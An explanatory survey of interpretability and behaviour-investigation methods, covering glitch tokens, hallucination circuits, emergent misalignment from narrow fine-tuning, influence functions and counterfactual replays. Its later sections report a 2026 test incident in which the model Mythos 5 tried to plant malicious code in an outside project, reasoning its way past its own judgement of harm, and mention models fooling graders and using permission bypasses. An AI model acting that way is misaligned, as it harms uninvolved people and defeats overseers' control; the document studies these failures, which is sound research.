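A rival account holds that attacks exploit patterns that help to predict the right answer. Ilyas and colleagues supported it in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered pictures slightly so that a network mistook them for another class, then labelled them with that class. A new network trained only on these pictures did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The alterations must therefore have contained useful information about the classes, which is hard to explain if they only caused accidental interference. A defender of superposition could reply that in networks trained on similar data, features may share neurons in similar ways, so the second network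 could have learned from the first one's interference.

Superposition can't be necessary for every adversarial example, because even a classifier that only adds up weighted pixels, and so has no hidden neurons to share, can be fooled. If it has 10,000 pixels with weights of 0.05 or −0.05, changing each pixel by 0.01 in the most harmful direction shifts the total by 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5, which could easily reverse the decision. The stronger activity that Kang and colleagues saw on altered digits doesn't settle whether superposition is responsible, because an attack that pushes many small effects in the same direction would increase activity with or without shared neurons.

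## Tracing a strange behaviour to its cause inside the model

Theories of extrapolation describe how networks tend to respond to unfamiliar inputs, but they don't explain why a particular chatbot, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, names one he didn't help write. To explain a single behaviour, researchers usually look for a prompt that reliably produces it and a similar prompt that doesn't. They compare the model's internal activity on the two prompts and form a hypothesis about which difference causes the behaviour. They test it by changing that part of the activity and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

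In several published cases, though not all, the cause was a mechanism that works well on ordinary inputs but relies on a condition the strange input didn't meet. Such a failure also helps explain normal behaviour, because it reveals a condition that ordinary inputs nearly always satisfy.

### Repeating one word

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model asked to repeat a single word many times may begin correctly and then switch to unrelated text, some of which resembles passages from its training data. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this to how models treat the first token of a text.

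An attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention over the tokens so far, even when none of them is useful. Models learn to put the surplus on the first token, which adds little to the result. Researchers call this an attention sink, and it helps models write fluently. Yona and colleagues found that models create the sink in two steps. The first attention layer marks the first token, and one or two neurons in a later layer detect the mark and add very large values to that token's activity. These values make later layers attend to the token.

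The problem lies in how the model marks the first token. In Llama 2, heads in the first layer attend more to tokens that differ from the current one. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself. The layer therefore marks any token that has nothing different to attend to. In ordinary text only the first token meets this condition, but a token in a long run of identical words nearly meets it too.

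The arithmetic is simple. A head's output is a weighted average of what each token contributes. If every token contributes the same v, the weights don't matter:

0.2v + 0.3v + 0.5v = v.

These models use a token's position only to set the attention weights, so position can't distinguish the copies. The instruction before the repeated word contributes something different, but its share of the attention shrinks as the copies increase. If a ten-token instruction gets the same attention per token as the copies, its share is 50% after ten copies and about 1% after a thousand. Yona and colleagues proved that as the number of copies grows, the model's representation of the last copy approaches the one the word would have if it were the whole text.

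The researchers tested the explanation by disabling the suspected neurons, which shrank the very large values on both the first token and the repeated ones. When they held a neuron at its ordinary level on every token after the first, the model kept repeating the word in the examples they give. They also predicted a new kind of failure from this explanation. Single attention heads in Llama 2 handle whole groups of words, so a sequence of different words from one group should also activate the neurons, and it did.

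The number of copies needed to create a false sink ranged from about 450 in Llama 1 to 4,000 in a version of Llama 3. Some words, such as "dust", didn't create one in Llama 2 at all, and the researchers don't know why. The way the first layer marks the first token also seems specific to Llama 2. The account doesn't explain why a model with false sinks would produce text from its training data.

### Tokens that training left out

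The list of tokens a model can use comes from a separate program, the tokenizer, which developers often build from a smaller collection of text than they use to train the model. A string can be common enough in the tokenizer's text to get its own token but almost absent from the model's training text. The best-known example, the Reddit username " SolidGoldMagikarp", caused some models to produce erratic answers. People call such tokens glitch tokens.

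A model stores an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that represents the token in its calculations. Training adjusts these numbers when the token appears. If the token never appears, they stay near their starting values or shrink towards zero. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used this to find undertrained tokens without running the model. In models with separate input and output embeddings, they looked for input embeddings with an unusually small norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers.

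Some models use one table for both, and there even an unused token's embedding changes, because training keeps making it less likely as an output. It does much the same to all unused tokens, so their embeddings end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo averaged the embeddings of tokens known to be unused, which gives a reference u, and calculated for every other embedding e

distance = 1 − (e · u) / (|e| |u|).

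The distance is 0 when e and u point the same way, so a small value suggests that training neglected the token.

Land and Bartolo then tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens with prompts that would make a model almost certain to repeat an ordinary token. They counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. For one model, OLMo, the training data are public, so they could compare the distances with how often each token had occurred, and they found a strong correlation. When they ran the prompts on all 49,575 tokens they could test, 191 failed, and 175 of those were among the suspicious 2%.

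OLMo uses the same tokenizer as an older model, GPT-NeoX, whose developers built the tokenizer from that model's own training data. OLMo was trained on different text. Prompting confirmed only 10 glitch tokens in GPT-NeoX but 178 in OLMo. This difference would be expected if glitch tokens result from a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model, although the two models differ in other ways too.

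Researchers have since also looked for glitch tokens by clustering embeddings, examining activity in later layers, or searching for tokens that leave the model most uncertain about what comes next (*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, 2026). In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the cause more directly by giving an unchanged model the same text divided into different tokens. When a model received "fortawesome" as a single token, it described a game about building forts, although the name belongs to a library of icons. When the word was split into other tokens, the model gave a relevant answer. Across ten models, the best division for each token fixed 85% of failures on average, so most failures were caused by the token rather than the word.

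Tang and colleagues used a broader definition of a glitch, counting any token that the model failed to repeat, spell or count the characters of. By this standard, 17% of the tokens in Llama 3.1 8B were faulty, while Land and Bartolo had confirmed fewer than half a percent in the closely related Llama 3 8B. Neglect in training probably explains only a small part of the larger figure, since models also miscount the letters of common words. Even for a neglected token, we know only that the model is working from nearly meaningless numbers, not why those numbers lead to one odd answer rather than another.

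### Invented facts

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes makes things up. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million features. For a given prompt, they then drew a graph of which features contributed to which others and to the answer. Because the graph describes the imitation, they used it to form hypotheses, which they tested on the original model.

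When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no record of him. The graph contained a group of "can't answer" features that seemed to be active by default whenever a user asked the assistant something. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activated features for familiar people and known answers, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. So the model seems to decline unless other features suppress this default. This fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning determines what a model does with questions it can't answer.

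When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named apparently random sports, including chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave uncertain answers such as "Hypothetical".

On the Karpathy question, the same mechanism failed without any interference. The model named a famous image recognition paper that Karpathy did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because his name is familiar, and they inhibited the refusal. Strongly suppressing these features eventually made the model decline. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's less famous authors, the model declined without any intervention. Recognising a name is usually a good sign that the model knows something about the person, but a poor guide to whether it can name one of that person's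 papers.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) supports part of this account with different models and methods. It identified internal directions for known and unknown names, and changing activity along them made a chat model refuse questions about familiar subjects or invent details about unfamiliar ones. The directions came from the model before chat training, which suggests that chat training repurposed an existing signal.

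Activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan question wasn't enough to make the model refuse, which didn't fit the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues also had to make changes that were large compared with the features' normal activity to get interesting effects, so they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Changes that large may also disrupt the model in unnatural ways, so their effects are weaker evidence of how it normally works.

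### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). A model fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice, for example, suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

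They hypothesised that the model had learned many kinds of character, including villains, from its original training text. Some of these characters are more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice. Strengthening such a character therefore helps the model match the fine-tuning examples, but it also makes the model behave like that character in other ways.

The researchers looked for these characters using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They measured each feature's average activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most, averaged over nine misaligned models. They then "steered" GPT-4o with each feature, adding its pattern to the model's activity while the model wrote its answers. Steering with ten of the features strongly produced misaligned answers, and suppressing the same features in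 the misaligned models reduced such answers.

The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The change in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the study. Its activity rose even when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, whereas behavioural tests detected misalignment only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on just 120 examples of secure code almost completely removed the misaligned behaviour.

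In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open-weight models. They chose candidate features partly by how much each had risen and partly by reading descriptions of them.

| Model | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
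| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 25% |

Only a fifth of the candidates worked, and those that had risen most were no more likely to work than the others. A list of the features that changed most would therefore have explained the behaviour poorly. As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered three of the models with 50 features each, chosen at random from those that had risen most. These features almost never produced coherent misaligned answers.

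A feature may also produce a behaviour when activated artificially without being its original cause. Activating the strongest features in Qwen and Gemma 2 made aligned models misaligned, but suppressing them didn't consistently remove the misalignment from fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning may have produced the misalignment in those models through other features.

Another possible objection is that a persona feature only describes a model that has already gone wrong. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) responds by identifying the persona patterns before any harmful fine-tuning and comparing their effects with those of random patterns. A rival explanation is that the model's ability to keep different characters apart has been damaged. To test between these explanations, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes fine-tuning a model on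 harmful examples while training it to preserve the differences between characters. If the assistant still shifts towards a villain, the damage can't be necessary for the shift.

The strange behaviour in this case came from fine-tuning, which changed the model itself, rather than from an ordinary mechanism meeting an unsuitable input. A request for quick ways to earn money is an ordinary question, and the original model handles it properly. An investigator who compared only prompts would therefore have missed the cause. The failure still showed that the original model already had representations of such characters.

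### Buttons that don't exist

An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as finding a product on a website. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues studied agents that try to use parts of a page that aren't there (*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, 2026). They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a list of the possible actions on each page, and in 33% of 2,071 steps it chose an action that wasn't on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that the list didn't include. It often seemed to be following a plan, such as searching, that the page didn't allow.

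Earlier research suggested that such inventions arise when layers that store general knowledge overpower the attention heads that bring in information from the prompt. If so, weakening those layers and strengthening the heads should help, but the best combination of the two fixed only 8.9% of the inventions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid actions. When the researchers amplified a single layer, the model produced invalid actions, but they were strings of meaningless characters rather than plausible buttons.

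A simpler method had much more effect. A probe that read the model's activity at the end of the prompt predicted inventions before the model wrote anything, with a score of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance. Changing the activity along the direction that a similar probe found at a slightly later point removed up to 85% of the inventions but turned 7% of valid actions into inventions. At these rates, 1,000 actions that originally included 326 inventions would include about 96.

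Even so, Aghzal and colleagues don't consider the behaviour explained. The direction lost much of its effect when they presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in a structured data format, so the effect must have depended partly on the format. The direction also doesn't identify which feature of a page leads the model to a bad plan. Scrambling the list of actions showed that the list mattered, but in about half of the valid steps the model had used the same element before and could recover it from its record of earlier actions.

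Agents are harder to study in this way because good comparisons are scarce. To study how a model recalls a capital city, a researcher can replace "France" with "Italy" and change nothing else, whereas two steps by a web agent usually involve different pages, tasks and histories. When the researchers removed the valid action that the model had chosen, it invented an action in only 38% of cases, and the rest of the run then took a different course. The behaviour itself may also be part of the problem, since nobody has yet found an ordinary mechanism whose limits would explain the inventions, and there may be no single mechanism behind them.

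### Finding the training examples responsible

If a model's features reveal a villainous character, one may want to know which training texts it came from. Training-data attribution tries to trace a behaviour back to particular training examples. The most direct way is to retrain the model without an example, as in the tests of memorisation, but doing this for every candidate takes far too much computation when the model is large. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. *Concept Influence* (2026) recounts that researchers first applied them to neural networks in the late 2010s and extended them to large language models in 2023.

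*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how models learn grammar, gives the formula in this form:

f(θ₋ᵢ) − f(θ) ≈ (1/N) qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

- θ stands for the model's weights after training on N examples, and θ₋ᵢ for the weights it would have had without example i.
- f is the quantity to explain, such as the probability of a strange answer. The left side is therefore the change in f if example i had been missing.
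- gᵢ is the gradient of the model's error on example i. It says how that error changes as each weight changes.
- q is the gradient of f. It says how the strange answer's probability changes as each weight changes.
- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training error curves as the weights move. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the loss of an example into a movement of the weights, which is large where the error is nearly flat and small where it curves steeply.

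We can check the formula on a model that predicts the waiting time at a clinic with a single weight, θ. Training minimises the average of ½(θ − xᵢ)² over 100 recorded times xᵢ, so the best θ is their average, say 20 minutes. One patient waited 120 minutes. For this patient, gᵢ is 20 − 120 = −100, and q and H are both 1, so the formula predicts that removing the patient's time from the data would change the estimate by −100/100 = −1 minute. The true change is (2,000 − 120)/99 − 20, or about −1.01 minutes.

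For a large network with 8 billion weights, H would have 8 billion rows and 8 billion columns, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped error surface, which isn't true of neural networks. In practice, the scores estimate something slightly different: how the trained model would shift if an example counted for less while a penalty kept the model close to its present state. Many researchers also divide each score by the size of the example's gradient, so that a few examples with very large gradients don't dominate every list.

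Researchers can check the scores by retraining. One common measure is the linear datamodeling score, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and predict each model's output by adding up the scores of the examples in its subset. The measure is the rank correlation between the predicted and true outputs, so 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports a best correlation of 0.11 for its method on a small language model, using 100 retrained copies and after a wide search for good settings.

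Part of the difficulty is that training is random, and *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes work that therefore treats an example's score as uncertain. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) instead explains one particular training run. It calculates each example's influence exactly for a fixed order of examples, then checks the predictions by retraining in the same order. Exact calculation requires training to be smooth, so that a small change in the data leads to a proportionally small change in the model. The scores are therefore valid only if the developers set up the training this way. Even an exact score describes only the effect of slightly changing an example's weight, and removing the example may have a different effect.

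Someone investigating a rare behaviour most needs to know whether the examples at the top of the list taught the model that behaviour. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested this by training one model with added examples that had a chosen property and one without them, to confirm that the examples caused the behaviour, and then checking whether influence functions ranked them highly. The top examples were relevant on average, but they didn't always have the property. How many did, and how the others were relevant, depended on the behaviour, the size of the model and the version of the method. Someone who looked only at the top few might therefore blame the wrong texts. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several findings that estimated influence corresponds only weakly to the effect of removing examples from a language model's training data or giving them more weight.

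How well attribution to training examples works should depend on how the model learned the behaviour. If the model memorised a photograph, a good method should give that photograph a high score, because the model's answer depends on it. If a thousand similar texts taught the model the same thing, each gets a low score because removing any one of them changes almost nothing, even though together they are the whole cause.

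Vetter and colleagues looked for the origin of the persona features with a simpler kind of attribution, ranking a million web documents by how strongly each activated a feature. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and control, and sarcastic opinion pieces. The companies behind the four models don't publish their training data, so it isn't publicly known whether the models were trained on these documents.

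The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the top documents to see whether this caused misalignment. Training on a feature's documents made the feature more active in 21 of 23 cases. When the researchers tidied the documents into questions and answers but kept the human wording, the misalignment rate peaked at 4.6%, in a run where 32% of the answers were incoherent. When another model wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, the rate reached 10.4%, with less than a tenth of the answers incoherent. Questions and answers based on random documents gave 4.0% in the same model. The subject of the documents therefore mattered, but so did the model's rewriting, which the researchers could not have learned from the ranking alone.

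### Whether the published cases are typical

These cases may look convincing because researchers publish the ones that worked. Lindsey and colleagues call their own examples "a biased sample" and report that their graphs gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They found signs that the model planned its rhymes in only about half of the poems they examined, and they can't tell whether it didn't plan the others or their method missed the plan.

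An individual explanation can be right even if the case was selected. If suppressing a signal makes the model stop inventing a paper, that is evidence about that prompt, however many other prompts the researchers gave up on. Lindsey and colleagues say they tried to choose their cases before running the experiments that tested them, so the results shouldn't have influenced the choice. But we can't estimate from these cases what share of strange behaviours has an explanation of this kind. At a success rate of one in four, reporting only the successes would make the method look four times as reliable as it is.

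Researchers can also select results within a single case. If each of 1,000 candidate features had a 1% chance of seeming to control a behaviour by accident, about ten would pass, which is as many as Wang and colleagues kept. They answer that the same ten also worked in the opposite direction in models that had already gone wrong. An accidental result would rarely pass both tests. Vetter and colleagues checked more directly by trying random features, which would have succeeded more often if steering itself caused misalignment. In the case of the repeated word, the best protection against this is that the researchers used the mechanism to predict, before testing, that different words from one group would set off the same neurons.

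The behaviours are also easier to study than many others. Wang and colleagues point out that they already knew what misbehaviour they were looking for, could reproduce it without much sampling, and had a version of the model from just before it appeared. Someone investigating a failure that occurs once in a million conversations may have a single record of it and no way to reproduce it. Unsuccessful attempts like the one with web agents are valuable because they show where the methods stop working, but researchers publish too few for anyone to calculate a success rate. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites several recent calls for interpretability claims that other people can reproduce and could prove false.

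The low success rate matters most when someone uses these methods to look for problems nobody has yet observed. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important computations in such a search. They write that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only slight evidence that it is safe.

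## Explaining an unexpected behaviour by changing the situation

An investigator can also test a proposed cause of a behaviour by changing that one thing in the input, running the model many times on the original and changed inputs, and comparing how often the behaviour occurs. This is called a counterfactual experiment, and it requires only the ability to run the model again, not access to its internal activity.

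Suppose a shop's chatbot often invents a returns policy when a customer mentions that the shoes were a gift. To test whether the gift matters, an investigator could delete the sentence about it and see whether the chatbot still invents the policy. But deleting the sentence also makes the message shorter, so a careful investigator would also try replacing it with one saying that the customer bought the shoes for work. If the chatbot invents the policy less often after the deletion but just as often after the replacement, the extra sentence matters but the gift doesn't.

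Experiments like this also provide a way to judge explanations. The true cause of a model's behaviour is usually unknown, so an explanation can't be compared with it directly. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a standard called counterfactual simulatability, under which a good explanation of a behaviour should help someone predict what the model will do on related inputs. In one case, Google's model Gemma made a coding error, and the proposed explanation was that a function's parameter names had caused the error. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent it.

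To measure how much an explanation helps, researchers can ask people or models to predict the effects of several edits, with and without the explanation. If they are right 70% of the time without it and 85% with it, the explanation adds 15 percentage points. An explanation adds nothing if it covers only a single prompt, or if it only repeats what anyone could have guessed, even if it is true.

Unlike fidelity, simulatability uses only inputs close to the behaviour in question, so an explanation can't score well just because it works on common inputs. The score still depends on which edits the researchers choose. The explanation about parameter names might correctly predict the effect of renaming them but not help predict what happens in another programming language.

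### How CHIVE investigates a behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues automated these experiments in a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It works in four steps:

1. CHIVE runs the model under study on a set of prompts, collecting 30 responses to each.
2. A second model reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. An investigating agent runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. In each one it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how much the frequency of the behaviour changes.
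4. An independent judge reviews the experiments and scores how well they support the agent's explanation.

CHIVE has carried out thousands of investigations into behaviours that the researchers don't choose in advance. Most of the behaviours are fairly simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story. The second model can only flag behaviour it classifies as surprising, so it may miss a fault that it classifies as normal.

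Each investigation produces a written explanation and a set of measured results. Karvonen and colleagues treat only the results as established, because a language model writes the explanations and many of them probably leave out important details or are partly wrong. For example, an experiment might show that renaming the parameters prevents the coding error. That wouldn't necessarily mean the old names were misleading, since the new ones might have given the model a useful hint.

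### What thirty runs can show

Suppose the shop's chatbot invents the policy in 18 of 30 runs when the customer mentions a gift and in 6 of 30 when the customer doesn't. The rate falls from 60% to 20%. The standard error, which measures how much such a difference typically varies by chance, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 30 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 30) ≈ 0.115.

The fall of 0.40 is about 3.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A fall from 50% to 35% would be only about 1.2 standard errors, and 30 runs would often be too few to detect it.

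The more edits an investigator tries, the more likely it is that one will seem to work by chance. If 15 edits have no effect, and each has a 5% chance of seeming to have one, the chance that at least one will seem to work is about 54%. An investigator can guard against this by repeating the most successful experiment with new runs. Rerunning the original prompt also helps. A behaviour chosen because it was frequent in the first 30 responses may have been unusually frequent by chance, and it would then become less frequent even if nobody changed the prompt.

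A rare behaviour is much harder to study this way. If a model does something once in 1,000 runs, the chance of seeing it at all in 30 runs is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%. Even if it appears, one occurrence in 30 runs can't show whether an edit reduced the rate. The table shows how many runs of each version an investigator would need to detect a two-thirds drop as clearly as in the chatbot example.

| Original rate | Rate after the edit | Runs needed of each version |
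|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 30 |
| 6% | 2% | about 570 |
| 0.6% | 0.2% | about 6,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,000 | about 36,000 |

CHIVE is therefore better suited to unexpected behaviour than to rare behaviour. The difficulty arises when an ordinary prompt produces the behaviour only rarely. If a strange prompt produces it most of the time, 30 runs are plenty once the investigator has found that prompt, even if people would seldom write it.

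### Predictions from a model's internal activity

Karvonen and colleagues used the measured results to test whether tools that read a model's internal activity improve predictions. The predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, received a transcript, a behaviour and one proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use one of three tools up to five times: a sparse autoencoder, a natural-language autoencoder (which describes activity in words) or an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity).

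All three tools had helped in earlier "auditing games", in which investigators studied models that researchers had deliberately fine-tuned. In this test, however, predictors with a tool did no better than those that only read the transcript. This held for two models under study and three families of predictors, and attempts to get the predictors to use the tools better did not change the result.

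The tools sometimes gave useful information. For the coding error, the natural-language autoencoder described the model as probably generating a random integer "between min and max", which helped the predictor work out that the parameter names were responsible. But in other cases the tools missed the relevant information or misled the predictor, which cancelled out the gains.

Karvonen and colleagues also found that the tools' outputs usually mentioned both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but almost never how the two were connected. The cause and the behaviour were usually already in the transcript. The predictor had to infer the connection from thousands of words of output that didn't address it.

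These predictors could only read the activity. In the studies of repeated words and villainous characters, researchers also changed the activity and observed what happened, so the negative result doesn't count against those explanations. But it does make relying on a reading alone riskier. Anthropic often uses such tools in its system cards, which report its tests of new models.

Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons for caution in applying their result to system card investigations. The behaviours in system cards tend to be more sophisticated, such as writing code to fool a grader, and a model may represent them more distinctly. Investigators may also focus on unusually specific or surprising outputs, which could be more informative than the average output in the test. And system cards often describe what a model believed, for example that a way around its permissions was legitimate,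 rather than predict the effect of an edit.

But such a claim usually implies a prediction. Learning that the model thought the bypass was legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have used the bypass otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the model's internal activity. They also recommend reporting separately what a reader could already see in the transcript, because most case studies in system cards don't include this comparison.

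### Training models to predict their own responses

The researchers also used the results to train two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, to judge from their own transcripts whether a given edit would change their behaviour. Both became better at judging edits from investigations they had not seen in training, including some based on a different source of transcripts.

A further test used questions with a planted hint, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". Each model had to predict whether it would have answered differently without the hint. Both models did substantially better than before training, though the training data contained no such examples. Earlier work had mostly trained models on hints and found that the improvements carried over only narrowly, such as from one hint format to another.

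A model that predicts its own behaviour well may have learned how language models in general respond to edits, rather than observing its own workings. One could test this by training a different model on the same transcripts. If it predicted the first model's behaviour just as well, there would be no evidence that the first model has special access to its own workings. Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words had weaker and mixed results, so a model that can predict the effect of an edit may still be unable to say why the edit matters.

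### Replaying the July 2026 incident

Investigators can sometimes study a serious incident in the same way, even if it happened only once. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing several models on a cybersecurity challenge. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time, and the usual cyber safeguards were off.

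In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and the other was among the 79 runs with other models.

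Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas" and reasoned that they were simulated, so it might have made an honest mistake about who was part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by replaying the incident with different information.

The researchers used compaction. When the record of a long task becomes too long for a model to take in, the model writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, replaced misleading words such as "personas", and made up to 16 further edits. Some of these edits stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Others removed details that the model had cited as evidence of a simulation.

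Mythos 5 then continued the task for up to 50 turns. A second program, which had no internet access, simulated realistic responses to the model's actions, so nothing the model did could affect anyone. The researchers ran 25 replays with no edits and 25 for each even number of edits from 2 to 16. They counted the attack as continuing if the model carried out, attempted or prepared for a harmful action against the maintainer. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person and whether the maintainer was within the scope of the test.

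After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a true rate as low as about 89%, so the edits may have had a small effect on its actions, but not a large one.

An explicit prohibition had much more effect. When the researchers added a section saying that the maintainer was real and out of scope, and that the model must not attack, the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues still find those three runs concerning, though they note that such instructions would normally come from the user or developer, not from the model's own summary. An instruction in the usual place might have worked better.

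These results count strongly against the explanation that the model simply lacked information, since the edits should have corrected that. The model's beliefs during the attack are harder to determine. Järviniemi and colleagues repeated their questions after every turn of the replays with 16 edits, and as the attack went on, Mythos 5 answered more often that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers also had another model review what Mythos 5 had learned along the way. It found evidence against a connection between the maintainer and the test in 18 of the 25 runs, evidence for one in one run, and no evidence either way in the other six.

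The researchers think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that its wish to complete the task influenced its conclusions about whether the attack was acceptable. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and found no clearly bad arguments for the opposite conclusion. One of the 15 was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 pointed this out in 90% of its answers, although many human programmers use such assistants. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these bad arguments, so Mythos 5's errors can't be due simply to a lack of ability.

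The number of bad arguments is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a model that more often concludes that someone is simulated will give more arguments for that conclusion, good and bad. The increase during the attack is stronger evidence, because the model became surer without receiving any information that justified it. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let a model finish its task, but they call their evidence relatively indirect because they don't have details of the training.

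Mythos 5 may have kept going partly because it tends to follow a plan it has already started. The edited summary still contained a ranked list of next steps, most of which continued the attack. Replays without the list would help separate this tendency from motivated reasoning.

The replays also began late in the story. The probability of an attack like this in a new run is

probability of reaching this point × probability of continuing from it.

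The experiment concerns only the second factor. Starting late made it practical, because the behaviour then occurred nearly every time, whereas it might have taken many full runs to reappear. But the experiment can't explain why Mythos 5 turned to the software project in the first place, when it took no unsanctioned action in most of its original runs.

### Other models and other scenarios

Other models also acted against their stated judgement. Järviniemi and colleagues report that six of the seven models in their main comparison often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. But when the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models, all from Anthropic.

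To see whether the behaviour was specific to this incident, they also created 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each began with a summary of failed attempts, at a point when the model had not yet chosen to attack anyone outside the test. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rate was 8% or less for the other six models, and zero for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

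An attack rate of zero may only mean that the attack was too difficult for the model. When GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 and the older Claude Opus 4.8 didn't go through with an attack, their stated reasons were mainly practical obstacles. For the newer Anthropic models, the stated reasons were mostly that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. If these are the real reasons, removing the obstacles should increase the attack rate in the first group but not in the second. Another experiment could test this.

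It isn't clear why the newer Anthropic models did better. They raised the possibility that someone was testing their alignment (whether they would act as intended) much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute it to training.

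The same problem limits replays in general, because a model may behave differently when it recognises one. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because it stated in 89% of the simulated challenges that the responses to its actions were fabricated. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 9% of its replays, so its results are more likely to reflect what it would do in a real situation. As models get better at detecting simulations, investigators will need more realistic replays to learn from them.

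### Necessary and sufficient causes

Removing a suspected cause may change nothing even if it contributed to the behaviour, because another cause may have been enough to produce the behaviour alone. If any one of several misleading details had been enough to keep Mythos 5 attacking, removing them one at a time would have shown no effect. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the risk of missing such causes by making all 16 edits at once in the strongest version of their test.

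Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) give exact definitions for such cases in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*. Their main example is a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles. If the car hits one, reproducing the crash requires knowing which obstacles are enough to cause it, and preventing it requires knowing which ones to remove.

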